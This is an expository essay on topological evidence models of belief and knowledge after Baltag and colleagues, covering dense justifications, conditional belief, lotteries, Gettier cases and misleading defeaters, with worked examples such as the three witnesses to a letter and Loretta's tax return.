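The strengthening definition uses neither topology nor justifications, but it is equivalent to having a justification. *Knowledge on a Budget* gives an intuitive reading of the connection, in which any combined evidence can serve as an "objection" to P. P is justified if, for each objection, the agent has a "response" that supports P and is consistent with the objection.

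The proof is easier with combined evidence than with bodies of evidence. Suppose the agent can strengthen any combined evidence to combined evidence that supports P. We want to show that Int(P) is dense.

Let e be any combined evidence. By assumption, there is combined evidence e′ that lies inside both e and P. Since e′ is open and lies inside P, it also lies inside Int(P), the largest open set inside P. Combined evidence is never empty, so e′ contains a world, and that world belongs to both e and Int(P). Int(P) therefore meets all combined evidence, so it is dense.

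Conversely, suppose a dense open set U lies inside P, and let e again be any combined evidence. Then U ∩ e is open and non-empty, so it includes some combined evidence, which is stronger than e and supports P.

The same result holds for finite bodies. If the pieces of one finite body have intersection e, and the pieces of another have intersection e′ contained in e, then the union of the two bodies is a finite body with intersection e′.

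Baltag and colleagues list several equivalent ways of stating that an agent believes P:

- The agent can extend every finite body of evidence to a finite body that supports P.
- The agent has a justification for P.
- Int(P) is dense.
- The complement of P is nowhere dense.
- The formula [∀]◇□P is true.

Int(P) is the weakest justification for P, so checking this one set is enough to determine whether the agent believes P. The nowhere-dense condition follows from the duality of interior and closure. The complement of Cl(Int(P)) is Int(Cl(not-P)), so Cl(Int(P)) is the whole space exactly when Int(Cl(not-P)) is empty, that is, when not-P is nowhere dense.

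In the last formula, [∀] means "at every possible world". Since □ is interior and ◇ is closure, ◇□P is true at every world exactly when the closure of Int(P) is the whole space. This means that, whichever world is actual, no true evidence rules out that the agent has true evidence for P. The formula defines belief using only □ and [∀]. Van Benthem and Pacuit had proved that belief cannot be defined using only [∀] and the operator E0, "some piece of evidence entails P", because E0 does not depend on how the pieces overlap.

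*Virtual Group Knowledge and Group Belief in Topological Evidence Models (Extended Version)* (2025) says more informally that rational agents base their beliefs only on "uncontroversial" evidence, which no other available evidence contradicts. This is correct if "evidence" includes arguments, which are unions of combined evidence, but too strict if it means only single pieces. Without Ben, for instance, Ada's and Cleo's statements contradict each other but still justify the belief "not day 5".

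### Where the two definitions agree and where they differ

The definitions agree whenever the agent has finitely many pieces of evidence, even if there are infinitely many worlds. More generally, they agree in every *maximally compact* model, where every body of evidence has the same intersection as some finite body. For example, suppose that for each natural number n, one witness states that the program stops at exactly step n. There are infinitely many pieces of evidence, but no two witnesses can both be right, so every body of evidence is finite and the model is maximally compact.

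For the first half of the proof, suppose every maximal body supports P, and take any finite body F. Some maximal body M includes F, and by maximal compactness some finite body G has the same intersection as M. Then F and G together form a finite body that extends F and has the same intersection as M, so it supports P because M does.

For the other half, suppose the agent can extend every finite body to one that supports P, and take any maximal body M. Again, some finite body G has the same intersection as M, and the agent can extend G to a finite body H that supports P. Every world that satisfies H also satisfies M. So every piece in H is consistent with M and, because M is maximal, belongs to M. Therefore M supports P.

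Outside this class, neither kind of belief implies the other. Baltag and colleagues show this with two models whose worlds are the natural numbers and one extra world. In the program example, the extra world is *never*, in which the program runs forever. The report "does not stop before step n" is now true at *never* and at every number from n upwards. In the table, "lower bounds" stands for all such reports, and "exact steps" for the reports "stops at exactly step n", one for each n.

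| Worlds | Evidence | Beliefs on the maximal-body definition | Beliefs on the strengthening definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | Lower bounds | Every proposition, including contradictions | Whatever is true at all but finitely many numbers |
| Numbers and *never* | Lower bounds | "The program never stops" and whatever follows from it | Whatever is true at *never* and at all but finitely many numbers |
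| Numbers and *never* | Lower bounds and exact steps | Only that one of the worlds is actual | "The program stops" and whatever follows from it |

If the only reports are lower bounds, *never* is the one world that satisfies them all. On the maximal-body definition, the agent concludes that the program never stops. On the strengthening definition, the agent does not, because any finite number of reports is consistent with the program stopping at some later step. Which verdict is better depends on whether an agent can draw a conclusion from infinitely many reports at once, since an agent who could would be right to conclude that the program never stops.

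When the agent also has the reports of exact steps, there are infinitely many maximal bodies. One consists of all the lower bounds and leaves only *never*. Each of the others contains the report of one exact step and the lower bounds compatible with it. Since each world satisfies one of these bodies, the only proposition they all support is the trivial one, which is true in every world. But on the strengthening definition, the agent believes that the program stops, because the agent can extend any finite set of lower bounds with the report of a sufficiently late step.

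Baltag and colleagues use this model only to separate the two definitions, but it also shows a drawback of their own. The lower bounds are consistent with each other and together entail that the program never stops, yet the agent believes that it will stop. This makes sense if the agent can only ever consult finitely many reports, but it is harder to accept if having evidence means being able to take all of it into account.

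### Why belief obeys KD45

Belief on the strengthening definition satisfies all the axioms of KD45. (Completeness, the fact that no further laws hold in all models, requires a comparison with relational models.)

Axiom K holds because the intersection of two dense open sets is dense and open. If the agent has justifications for P and for "P implies Q", their intersection is a justification for Q. Axiom D holds because the empty set is not dense, so the agent never has a justification for a contradiction. Necessitation holds because X is dense and open.

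The introspection axioms 4 and 5 hold because the agent has the same evidence at every world, so BP is either true everywhere or false everywhere. If BP is true everywhere, X justifies BP, so the agent believes that they believe P. If BP is false everywhere, X justifies ¬BP, so the agent believes that they do not believe P. Axiom T fails, as it should, since the agent in the letter example believes "day 2 or 3" even if the letter went out on day 5.

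Introspection therefore comes from the assumption that models are uniform, not from the definition of belief. When evidence may vary between worlds, van Benthem and Pacuit claim only K, D and necessitation for their own notion of belief. They describe a model with two worlds in which the agent has evidence for p only where p is false. For example, a witness might assert p when it is false and otherwise keep silent. The agent then believes p where it is false and has no opinion where it is true. An agent who believes p believes they are in the world where p is true, and so believes that they do not believe p, which violates axiom 4.

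### Conditional belief

An agent may want to know what to believe assuming that some proposition Q is true. Some pieces of evidence may be inconsistent with Q, so the agent cannot simply intersect every piece with Q. Van Benthem and Pacuit have the agent ignore the inconsistent pieces when reasoning under this assumption.

Baltag and colleagues adapt the strengthening definition to conditional belief. They call a body of evidence *Q-consistent* if all its pieces are true together at some world in Q. The agent believes P conditional on Q, written B^Q P, if and only if every finite Q-consistent body extends to a finite Q-consistent body that supports "Q implies P".

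Let Q be "day 4 or 5". Ada's and Ben's statements are both inconsistent with Q, so the agent sets them aside. Cleo's "day 3 or 4" remains, and together with Q it leaves only day 4. So the agent believes "day 4" conditional on Q.

The definition mentions Q-consistency twice, and both mentions are necessary. If the agent also had to extend bodies that are inconsistent with Q, such as Ada's statement, they would have no conditional beliefs at all, because no extension of such a body is Q-consistent. If the extended body did not have to be Q-consistent, the agent could add Ada's and Ben's statements to X. Together these entail "day 2", which is incompatible with Q and so supports "Q implies P" for every P. Evidence that Q is false would then count as evidence for every P on the assumption that Q is true.

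The agent believes P conditional on Q when the part of Int(Q → P) that lies in Q is dense in Q, meaning that its closure includes Q. Equivalently, P has a justification when Q is treated as a space of its own, whose open sets are the intersections of the original open sets with Q. Ordinary belief is the case in which Q is the whole space X.

An agent can lose a belief by assuming a condition. Suppose the agent in the letter example, who believes "day 2 or 3", assumes that the letter went out on an odd day. Ada's and Ben's statements together entail "day 2", so they can't both be true under this assumption. Ada's statement now supports "day 1", while Ben's and Cleo's support "day 3", so the agent believes only "day 1 or 3". If the agent instead assumes an even day, Ben's and Cleo's statements can't both be true, and the agent believes only "day 2 or 4".

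The agent thus believes "day 2 or 3", but neither conditional on an odd day nor conditional on an even day. They can foresee that they would give up the belief whichever of the two they learned. This is because the belief depends on Ben's agreement with both of the other witnesses, and each answer makes his agreement with one of them irrelevant. Van Benthem and Pacuit give another example of this pattern and point out that it cannot arise in models that rank all worlds by plausibility on a single scale.

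Two related principles do hold. First, an agent who believes P conditional on Q, and also conditional on R, believes P conditional on "Q or R". In particular, if the agent believes P conditional on the day being odd, and also conditional on it being even, they already believe P. Second, if the agent already believes Q, assuming Q does not remove any of their other beliefs, because the intersection of the justifications for Q and for the other belief is still dense.

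### Is a justified belief true in almost all worlds?

Baltag and colleagues say that the agent believes what is true in "almost all" possible worlds, because the exceptions to a belief form a nowhere dense set. Bjorndahl and Özgün, who reach a similar account of belief by a different route, speak of "most" possible alternatives. Nowhere dense sets behave in some ways as negligible sets should. Every subset of a nowhere dense set is nowhere dense, the union of two nowhere dense sets is nowhere dense, and the whole space is never nowhere dense.

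A set of worlds is negligible, or nowhere dense, if the agent can strengthen any combined evidence so as to exclude it. "Almost all" therefore has little to do with the number of worlds. In the letter example, the agent believes "day 2 or 3", which is true in two worlds out of five. If there were a thousand possible days and a single witness who said "day 1", the agent would believe "day 1", and the other 999 days would form a nowhere dense set.

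A justified belief need not be large if we measure size by probability. Suppose the possible worlds are the numbers in [0,1], and the agent has a piece of evidence for every open interval, however short. This evidence is as contradictory as it could be and favours no part of [0,1] over any other, so a natural choice for the probability of an interval is its length. We can then construct a justified belief that is almost certainly false.

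Let ε be any small positive number. The rational numbers in [0,1] can be arranged in a sequence. Let U be the set of points in [0,1] covered by an open interval of length ε/4 around the first rational number, one of length ε/8 around the second, and so on, halving the length each time. The total length of U is at most ε/4 + ε/8 + … = ε/2. U is open, and it is dense because it contains every rational number in [0,1] and every interval in [0,1] contains one. The agent therefore has a justification for U, although its probability is less than ε. If ε is one in a million, the agent believes something that is false with a probability of more than 99.9999%.

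High probability is not enough for belief either. The proposition "the number is irrational" has probability 1, since the rational numbers have total length zero. But every interval contains rational numbers, so the agent has no argument for this proposition and does not believe it.

The agent has justified beliefs with a probability as close to zero as we like under any standard probability measure, not just length. Standard probability is *countably additive*, meaning that the probabilities of an infinite sequence of mutually exclusive propositions add up to the probability of their union. Under any such measure, at most countably many individual numbers have a positive probability, so we can choose a sequence of numbers that each have probability zero and that together are dense in [0,1]. Around each of them there are intervals of arbitrarily low probability, and the construction works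 as before.

This is awkward for Baltag and colleagues, who hold that their notion fits Robert Stalnaker's view of belief as subjective certainty. If being certain of a proposition means giving it probability 1, this agent can be certain of everything they believe only if their probabilities are not countably additive. Probabilities that are only *finitely* additive can give every belief probability 1, because any finite number of the agent's beliefs are true together at some world. The conflict, like the differences between the two definitions of belief, therefore arises because the topological agent combines finitely many propositions at a time, while standard probability theory also deals with infinite sequences.

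This conflict does not arise in finite models, because all the agent's beliefs are true together at one or more worlds. A measure that gives these worlds a total probability of 1 agrees with every belief. In the letter example, it would divide the probability between days 2 and 3. But the model does not require this measure. As *A Belief Model for Conflicting and Uncertain Evidence* (2023) points out, the topological framework is purely qualitative and does not distinguish pieces of evidence by how uncertain they are.

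The two kinds of smallness can also coincide in an infinite model if the agent has different evidence. For example, we can count a measurable subset of [0,1] as open if, for each of its members, the proportion of the surrounding interval that it fills approaches 1 as the interval shrinks. These sets form a topology in which the nowhere dense sets are exactly those of length zero, so an agent with this topology believes a proposition exactly when it has probability 1. But "the number is irrational" is now an open set, so the agent must have evidence that no finite series of measurements could provide.

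Reasoning about what is normally true raises the same issue. In *Default consequence relations from topology and measure theory*, Koutras, Liaskos and colleagues (2022) interpret "if A, then normally B" as "B is true in most situations where A is true". They compare a topological and a measure-theoretic sense of "most" and obtain different logics. The measure-theoretic logic is in line with probabilistic approaches. Their topological sense is more permissive than the one that defines belief, because they count every dense set as large, even if it includes no dense open set. The rational and the irrational numbers would then both be large.

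### Lotteries

Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox, from 1961, is the standard test for accounts that link belief to probability. *Possible World Partition Sequences* (2013) describes it with a hundred tickets, exactly one of which will win. Each ticket has a 99% chance of losing. If that is enough for belief, a person will believe of each ticket that it will lose. If they also believe the conjunction of their beliefs, they will believe that all the tickets will lose, which contradicts their knowledge that one will win.

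In the topological account, an agent who believes two propositions also believes their conjunction, so the account has to reject the link between belief and high probability. Suppose the agent's evidence doesn't distinguish between the tickets in a lottery. If they had a justification for "ticket 1 loses", they would have one for every other ticket too. The intersection of these justifications would be a justification for "all tickets lose", which is impossible. So the agent does not believe of any ticket that it will lose, however many tickets there are.

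This is true even if the agent has a separate piece of evidence against each ticket. Every maximal body then contains all but one of these pieces, and implies that the ticket whose piece is missing will win. Since this ticket differs from one maximal body to another, the agent believes only that one of the tickets will win. *Limitations of Skeptical Default Reasoning* (2013) describes the same result for systems that accept only what all maximal sets of default assumptions have in common. Such a system does not allow the conclusion that ticket 4711 will lose in a million-ticket lottery.

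That paper treats this as a serious problem, and *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* gives the reason, which is that people who buy a lottery ticket should carry on with their lives on the assumption that they will not win. A defender of the topological account can reply that one can act on a high probability without believing the proposition. But the account would be easier to defend if the beliefs it allows were always at least as probable as the ones it rules out. They are not, because the agent with a trillion tickets does not believe that a given ticket will lose, while the agent with all the intervals believes a proposition that is almost certainly false.

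The result is different for an infinite lottery in which the winning ticket is a number in [0,1] and the agent again has every open interval as evidence. As with exact heights, the agent has a justification for "ticket r will lose" for every number r, and so believes each of these propositions. They also believe that some ticket will win. *First-Order Conditional Logic Revisited* uses a similar pair of beliefs, that any particular person typically loses and that someone typically wins, to test logics of default reasoning. Topological belief passes the test in this case because the agent combines only finitely many beliefs, and ruling out finitely many tickets always leaves others that could win.

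The finite lottery causes more trouble when the agent has evidence about only some of the tickets. Suppose that for each of tickets 1 to 99, the agent treats its 99% chance of losing as a piece of evidence that it will lose, but has not yet considered ticket 100. These 99 pieces of evidence are consistent with each other, and together they entail that ticket 100 will win. Since every piece of evidence is compatible with ticket 100 winning, the agent has a justification for believing that it will win, and does believe it, although the probability is 1%. When the agent adds a piece of evidence that ticket 100 will lose, they give up this belief and return to believing only that some ticket will win.

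Baltag and colleagues' definition of evidence does not rule out lottery cases, because it allows default assumptions and biases to count as evidence, and "this ticket will lose" is a very natural default assumption. The best response is that a low chance of winning is not evidence that a ticket will lose in the way that a report of the draw would be. But the definition does not enforce this distinction, so a modeller who wants to avoid such cases has to decide separately which high probabilities to admit as evidence.

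## Knowledge as correctly justified belief

In the letter example, the agent believes that the letter went out on day 2 or 3, regardless of the actual day. But the agent's knowledge must depend on the facts, since nobody can know something false. Baltag and colleagues define two notions of knowledge, one that requires certainty and one that requires only a true justification.

### Infallible knowledge

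An agent knows P *infallibly*, written [∀]P, if P is true at every possible world. So [∀]P is true everywhere if P = X, and nowhere otherwise. The possible worlds are those compatible with the agent's *hard information*, van Benthem's term for information that no later discovery can overturn. Infallible knowledge obeys S5 and is standard in game theory and computer science.

The agent in the letter example knows infallibly that the letter went out on one of the five days, but nothing more specific. Baltag and colleagues think that most facts of science and everyday life don't meet this standard, and that very little does apart from logical truths and perhaps what people know by introspection.

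### Defeasible knowledge

An agent knows P *defeasibly* at a world x, written KP, if they have a justification for P that is true at x. In topological terms, some dense open subset of P contains x. This knowledge is defeasible because even true new evidence can destroy it. From here on, "know" without qualification means "know defeasibly".

The agent's beliefs about the letter are the same on every day, but their knowledge is not:

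| Actual day | Strongest belief | Strongest proposition the agent knows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day 2 or 3 | Day 1, 2 or 3 |
| 2 or 3 | Day 2 or 3 | Day 2 or 3 |
| 4 | Day 2 or 3 | Day 2, 3 or 4 |
| 5 | Day 2 or 3 | One of the five days |

KP is equivalent to BP ∧ □P, which means that the agent believes P and has true evidence for it. The justification for the belief and the true evidence may be different sets, but their union is always a true justification, as the definition requires. On day 1, for example, Ben's "day 2 or 3" justifies "day 1, 2 or 3" but is false. Ada's "day 1 or 2" is true and supports the same conclusion, but it conflicts with other evidence. The union of the two is open, contains the actual world and lies inside the conclusion, and it is dense because Ben's statement is. As with belief, checking one set is enough, because the agent knows P if Int(P) is dense and contains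 the actual world.

### Why a justified true belief may not be knowledge

Suppose the letter went out on day 5. The proposition "day 2, 3 or 5" is then true, and the agent believes it because it follows from Ben's statement. But all three witnesses are wrong, and the agent's only true evidence is the trivial X. The interior of {2, 3, 5} is {2, 3}, which does not contain 5, so the agent does not know the proposition.

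Gettier's *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963) became famous for this pattern. In one of its two cases, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, although he has no idea where Brown is. Jones does not own a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is true and justified, but it is not knowledge. In a topological model, Smith's only non-trivial piece of evidence is "Jones owns a Ford". This is also the interior of the disjunction, and it is false at the actual world.

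In the other case, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a certain job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. He infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself will get the job, and he too has ten coins in his pocket. The evidence that Jones has ten coins is true, but it does not entail the conclusion without the false evidence that Jones will get the job.

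Gettier assumed that a justified belief can be false, and that whatever a person correctly deduces from a justified belief is also justified. Topological belief satisfies both assumptions, so we should expect it to allow Gettier cases.

They can also occur when the agent has a great deal of true evidence. Suppose again that the agent has every open interval in [0,1] as evidence, and let P be the proposition that the value is not 1/n for any positive whole number n. The exceptions are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which come arbitrarily close to 0, so their closure also contains 0. Every interval contains numbers outside this closure, so its interior is empty. The exceptions are therefore nowhere dense, and the agent believes P at every world.

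P is true at 0, but every open interval around 0 contains 1/n for some large n, so no true evidence supports P, and the agent does not know it. The agent knows P at every other world where P is true. At 0.4, for instance, the interval (1/3, 1/2) is true evidence that excludes every 1/n. The agent's weakest justification for P is "neither 0 nor any 1/n", which is false at 0 and true at all the other worlds where P is true.

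In both examples, the agent has a true belief without knowledge at exactly the worlds that the closure adds to the exceptions. The exceptions to "day 2, 3 or 5" are days 1 and 4, and their closure adds day 5. Knowledge therefore coincides with justified true belief in a space only if every nowhere dense set is closed. Topologists call such spaces *nodec*. Mormann proves this result in *JTB Epistemology and the Gettier Problem* (2023) for somewhat different definitions, on which knowledge is the interior operator.

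Mormann also shows that the worlds where an agent has a justified true belief in a given proposition without knowing it always form a nowhere dense set. He concludes that the traditional definition of knowledge as justified true belief is "almost correct" and fails only in rare cases. But nowhere dense sets need not be small in the ordinary sense. In the earlier example of a thousand possible days and one witness who says "day 1", the agent also believes "not day 2". This belief is true on 999 days but is knowledge only on day 1, so on the other 998 days it is justified and true without being knowledge.

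He also proves that every space has a finer topology in which the agent has the same beliefs and knows all the true ones. He regards this change as a modest amount of learning. In the letter example, however, the finer topology would give the agent evidence for "day 2, 3 or 5" that is true on day 5, although none of the witnesses has provided such evidence.

### Clark's "no false lemma" account

Michael Clark replied to Gettier in 1963 that a belief is not knowledge if it rests on a false ground. *Outline of Clark's "Knowledge and Grounds"* (2012) describes two examples that led to the final version of his condition. In the first, Smith believes that Jones owns a Ford because Brown, who is usually reliable, told him so. Jones does own one, but Brown has confused him with someone else. In the second, Brown made the claim up, and it happens to be true. Smith's immediate ground is now true,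 but his reason for accepting it, that Brown knows what he is talking about, is false. Clark therefore required every ground in the chain to be true.

Baltag and colleagues interpret Clark as requiring only a true argument for P, and say their own account requires more. Suppose the letter went out on day 1. Ada's statement, "day 1 or 2", is then a true argument. But it conflicts with Cleo's false report, "day 3 or 4", so it is not a justification, and the agent does not know "day 1 or 2". Baltag and colleagues call Clark's test "local" because it checks only the evidence used in the argument, and their own "holistic" because it also checks the argument against the rest of the agent's evidence.

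Besides a true argument, Clark's account of knowledge requires that the person believe the proposition and be justified in believing it. If we take belief and justification in the topological sense, adding a true argument gives BP ∧ □P, which is K. So his account differs from the topological one only if his notion of justification allows a person to disregard conflicting evidence.

In another respect, Clark demanded more than K does. If Brown's claim is true and is a piece of evidence that nothing contradicts, then Smith knows, in the sense of K, that Jones owns a Ford, even if Brown made the claim up. In the logic of *Knowledge, Justification, and Reason-Based Belief* (Egré, Marty and Renne, 2014), an *adequate* reason supports only true propositions, but not every reason that supports only true propositions is adequate. In a topological evidence model, the only counterpart to adequacy is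 the truth of the evidence.

A modeller can still get Clark's verdict by describing the evidence differently. Suppose Smith is certain that Brown made the claim, and his piece of evidence is that Brown knows what he is talking about. Together these entail that Jones owns a Ford, so Smith believes it. If Brown is making the claim up, the evidence is false and Smith lacks knowledge, even though Jones owns a Ford. The definition of K gives the right answer here only because the model includes Smith's reason for trusting Brown.

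Shi (2020), in *No false grounds and topology of argumentation*, formalises Clark's theory by combining a topology with Dung's argumentation framework, which represents how arguments attack each other. One of Clark's notions of knowledge is justified belief with true grounds. In this formalisation, a person can have such knowledge of two propositions without having it of their conjunction. Shi proposes requiring a well-founded chain of true grounds instead. K does not have this problem, because the intersection of two true justifications is also a true justification.

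### Should unused false evidence matter?

One objection to the holistic account is that people should not lose knowledge because of false evidence they do not rely on. Suppose Ada watched someone post the letter on day 1. An agent who has spoken only to her knows "day 1 or 2". On Baltag and colleagues' account, another agent who has also heard Cleo's mistaken report does not know this. But Cleo's mistake has no bearing on what Ada saw, and it plays no part in the argument from Ada's statement.

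False evidence does not prevent knowledge if it is compatible with the justification. On day 2, Cleo's report is also false, but the agent still knows "day 2 or 3" because her report is consistent with Ben's. A false report about the weather would not prevent this knowledge either. The objection therefore concerns only false evidence that contradicts the argument.

There is a good reply in such cases. Nothing in the model favours Ada over Cleo, so the second agent does not believe "day 1 or 2", and it would be strange to say they know it. If a true argument were enough for knowledge, this agent would know "day 1 or 2" on day 1 and "day 3 or 4" on day 3, which is the same problem as with the two tape measures.

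The reply is weaker when the conflict is hard to notice. Twenty reports can together defeat an argument even if each is compatible with it. A person who has never combined the reports might still seem to know the conclusion. The definition suits an ideal reasoner, who would have noticed the conflict.

Egré and colleagues end with the related puzzle of whether someone who has both adequate and inadequate reasons for a proposition knows that it is true. Baltag and colleagues describe a correct justification as one that "doesn't involve any false evidence or arguments", but their formal definition is more permissive, because it requires only that the justification as a whole be true. On day 1, every justification the agent has for "day 1, 2 or 3" includes day 3, which Ben's and Cleo's statements wrongly support.

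This can turn a Gettier case into a case of knowledge. Suppose that Smith, besides his evidence about the Ford, has heard one rumour that Brown is in Barcelona and another that he is not. The rumours cancel out, so Smith has no belief about where Brown is. He still believes "Ford or Barcelona" only because he thinks Jones owns a Ford. But the union of "Jones owns a Ford" and "Brown is in Barcelona" is now open, dense and true, so Smith knows the disjunction under the definition.

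This seems wrong, because a rumour that Smith does not believe should not turn his lucky guess into knowledge. A defender could reply that an ideal reasoner considers every available argument, including the weak but true one that combines the Ford evidence with the rumour. Yet Smith's confidence in this combined argument comes entirely from the Ford evidence, which is false. The model represents which arguments are available to Smith but not which ones he bases his belief on. The logic of Egré and colleagues can at least represent whether an agent accepts a particular reason.

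### Knowing that one knows

An agent who knows P also knows that they know it. Suppose a dense open set U contains the actual world and lies inside P. Then U is a true justification for P at every world in U, so KP is true throughout U. U is therefore also a true justification for KP, so the agent knows that they know P.

An agent who lacks knowledge, however, does not always know that they lack it. If they do not believe P, they do know that they do not know it. Belief is the same at every world, so KP is false everywhere and X is a true justification for ¬KP. But if they believe P without knowing it, either because P is false or because they are in a Gettier case, they also believe that they know P. The worlds where they know P form the dense open set Int(P), which gives them a justification for "I know P". On day 5, for instance, the agent wrongly believes that they know "day 2, 3 or 5".

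Axiom 5 therefore fails for K in exactly the cases where an agent believes something without knowing it. Agents cannot recognize these cases by introspection, because their evidence and beliefs are the same as in the worlds where they have knowledge, and the worlds where they believe without knowing form a nowhere dense set.

Axiom .2 holds, although it fails for the interior operator on the real line. Suppose the agent cannot rule out that they know P. Then they must believe P, since otherwise they would know that they do not know it. Beliefs are consistent, so the agent does not believe not-P, and so knows that they do not know not-P. Baltag and colleagues get a logic of knowledge stronger than S4 by requiring justifications to be dense, without restricting the class of spaces.

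### Reliability, sensitivity and safety

Baltag and colleagues say that their account combines coherentism with "a strong reliabilist flavor", but it has less in common with reliabilism than this suggests. Reliabilists hold that knowledge must come from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Like reliabilists, Baltag and colleagues make knowledge depend on facts that the agent may be unable to check. But K requires only that the justification be true in the actual world. If Ada is the only witness and she chose her answer by rolling a die, the agent still knows "day 1 or 2" whenever Ada happens to be right.

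K also differs from *sensitivity*, the condition Robert Nozick proposed in 1981. A belief is sensitive if the person would not have held it had it been false. In the models of Baltag and colleagues, the agent has the same beliefs at every world, including worlds where those beliefs are false. If we restrict ourselves to the worlds in the model, only infallible knowledge is sensitive, and trivially so, because what is known infallibly is false at none of them. Baltag and colleagues give a different reason why their account is incompatible with sensitivity theories, namely that knowledge in their models is closed under entailment.

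This condition on knowledge is closer to *safety*, which Ernest Sosa defended in 1999. Roughly, a belief is safe if the person could not easily have been wrong, meaning that the belief is also true in nearby worlds. Similarly, an agent knows P at x only if P is true throughout some open set around x. But these open sets contain the worlds compatible with a piece of true evidence, which need not be worlds that could easily have been actual.

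The difference matters in a well-known example where a driver sees a real barn in an area where all the other "barns" are façades. Many philosophers deny that the driver knows it is a barn. Mormann represents the possible situations as points in a plane. The points on a diagonal line stand for the barns in this area, and all are fakes except the one at (0, 0). Every disc around (0, 0) contains some fakes, so a person there does not know that the barn is real.

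As in the example of Brown's testimony, this result depends on the modeller's choice of evidence, because the definition of K does not determine what the evidence is. If the driver's evidence is "this is a barn", and nothing contradicts it, then the driver knows it, however many façades there are nearby. If the evidence is instead "what looks like a barn around here is a barn", it is false, and the driver does not know that this is a barn.

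## Which new evidence can defeat knowledge

The driver who sees a real barn among façades would stop trusting their eyes if they heard about the façades. In the 1960s and 1970s, several philosophers argued that this fragility is what keeps a justified true belief from being knowledge. On their *defeasibility theory*, knowledge must be indefeasible, meaning that no further truth would undermine it. True new evidence can destroy K, so K seems not to qualify. But the theory's defenders soon made an exception for misleading truths, and Baltag and colleagues prove that K fits the theory if we define this exception in a particular way.

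### Beliefs and justifications that survive the truth

In this debate, a *defeater* of a belief is a truth that would remove the person's justification if they learned it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* stresses that an undiscovered defeater keeps the belief from being knowledge without making it unjustified.

In the simplest version, the *stability theory*, an agent knows P if and only if P is true, the agent believes P, and no new true information would make them give up this belief. Hintikka had already remarked in 1962 that people who claim to know something implicitly deny that further information would change their minds.

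One objection is that a belief may survive new evidence merely because the agent finds new reasons for it. *Defeasibility and Gettierization* (de Almeida and Fett 2016) discusses a case in which Dr. Lamb's student Linus drives a Lamborghini and shows her the car's title. She concludes that at least one of her students owns a Lamborghini. The car really belongs to Linus's cousin, who has the same name, but another of her students does own one. If Lamb learned the whole story, she would still believe her conclusion, but for a different reason. Keith Lehrer, Thomas Paxson and Peter Klein therefore required the justification to survive as well as the belief, which is the defeasibility theory proper.

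But both theories seem too strong. In an example from Lehrer and Paxson's 1969 paper, you see Tom Grabit steal a library book. Unknown to you, his mother claims that Tom was away and that his identical twin was in the library. She is deluded, and there is no twin. Learning only what she said would undermine your belief, but most people would say that you know Tom took the book.

In Klein's 1981 example, Loretta correctly works out that she owes $500 in tax and asks her accountant to check her return. The accountant finds no mistakes and means to write in a letter to her, "Your return contains no errors", but leaves out the word "no". Before opening the letter, Loretta seems to know what she owes, although reading it would make her doubt it.

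### The tax return as a topological model

Baltag and colleagues represent new evidence with *evidence addition*, which adds a non-empty proposition Q to the agent's pieces of evidence. The enlarged family generates a new topology. The new combined evidence consists of the old combined evidence and all its non-empty intersections with Q. Evidence addition removes no worlds and no old evidence, so Q is as fallible as the rest.

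Three worlds are enough for Loretta's case:

| World | What she owes | Accountant's reply | The letter reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 (actual) | $500 | Contains a slip | Errors |
| x2 | $500 | Accurate | No errors |
| x3 | Another amount | Accurate | Errors |

Besides X, Loretta has two pieces of evidence. Her calculation gives the proposition "I owe $500", O1 = {x1, x2}. Her trust in the accountant gives the proposition "the reply is accurate", O2 = {x2, x3}. Their intersection {x2} is also combined evidence. O1 overlaps all of these sets, so it is a justification, and it is true at x1. Loretta therefore knows that she owes $500.

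Loretta now reads the letter and adds the true evidence O3 = {x1, x3}, "the letter reports errors". The intersections of O3 with O1 and O2 are {x1} and {x3}, so each world by itself is now combined evidence. A dense set must therefore contain all three worlds, so Loretta believes only the trivial proposition X. She has lost both her knowledge of O1 and her belief in it, because {x3} contradicts O1.

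She does not believe O3 either, even though she has just read the letter, because her old evidence {x2} contradicts it. But the example does not depend on this. If she treats O3 as certain and discards x2, O1 leaves only x1 and O2 leaves only x3, so she still has no opinion about what she owes.

The dissertation *Defeasible Knowledge* examines the consequences of the idea that misleading evidence can destroy knowledge. In this model, one consequence is that Loretta cannot use the proposition "if the letter reports errors, the reply contains a slip" to dismiss the letter. The proposition is true at x1 and x2, so it is the same proposition here as O1. Loretta knows it before she opens the letter, but opening the letter destroys this knowledge.

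### How much the unrestricted theories demand

If every true proposition may count as new evidence, a single false piece of evidence can eliminate nearly all knowledge. Suppose the agent has a false piece of evidence e that does not entail P. Then e contains some world y where P is false. Let x be the actual world. If the agent adds the true proposition Q = {x, y} to its evidence, the intersection of e and Q is {y}, which contradicts P, so the agent stops believing P. This can happen even if e has no bearing on P, as a false weather report might not.

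The beliefs that survive are the propositions P for which the agent has true evidence and which every false piece of evidence entails. Such a P is safe because, after a truth is added, any combined evidence either is true, and so overlaps the agent's true evidence for P, or uses at least one false old piece, and so entails P. Without true evidence for P, adding "either P is false or x is the actual world" would destroy the belief.

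The same reasoning shows that Int(P), the agent's weakest justification for P, survives any new evidence that the belief survives, so the unrestricted stability and defeasibility theories coincide in these models. Baltag and colleagues say that a belief can be stable while its justification is not, but they support this with a model in which they consider only evidence that is not misleading.

### Defining misleading evidence

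Klein answered the tax case by calling a defeater misleading if it works by justifying a falsehood. The letter undermines Loretta's belief only by supporting the false claim that the accountant found errors. According to Baltag and colleagues, it supports that claim because she combines it with her older trust in the accountant, so their definition covers such combinations. A proposition Q is *misleading* at x if adding it produces some combined evidence that is new and false at x. In symbols, there is combined evidence e such that e ∩ Q is non-empty, was not combined evidence before, and does not contain x.

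In Loretta's case, the false combination is O2 ∩ O3 = {x3}. The other new combination, {x1}, is true and does not count against O1. O3 is also true, so a true proposition can be misleading. A new piece of false evidence is always misleading, because its intersection with X is the piece itself, so it is one of the false new combinations. Evidence the agent already has is never misleading, even if it is false, because combining it with the rest produces nothing new.

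The letter with the three witnesses is another example. On day 2, the agent knows "day 2 or 3". Suppose the agent then receives the true evidence "an even day". Together with Cleo's mistaken "day 3 or 4", it entails "day 4", which is new and false. The agent now believes only "day 2, 3 or 4", and so no longer knows "day 2 or 3".

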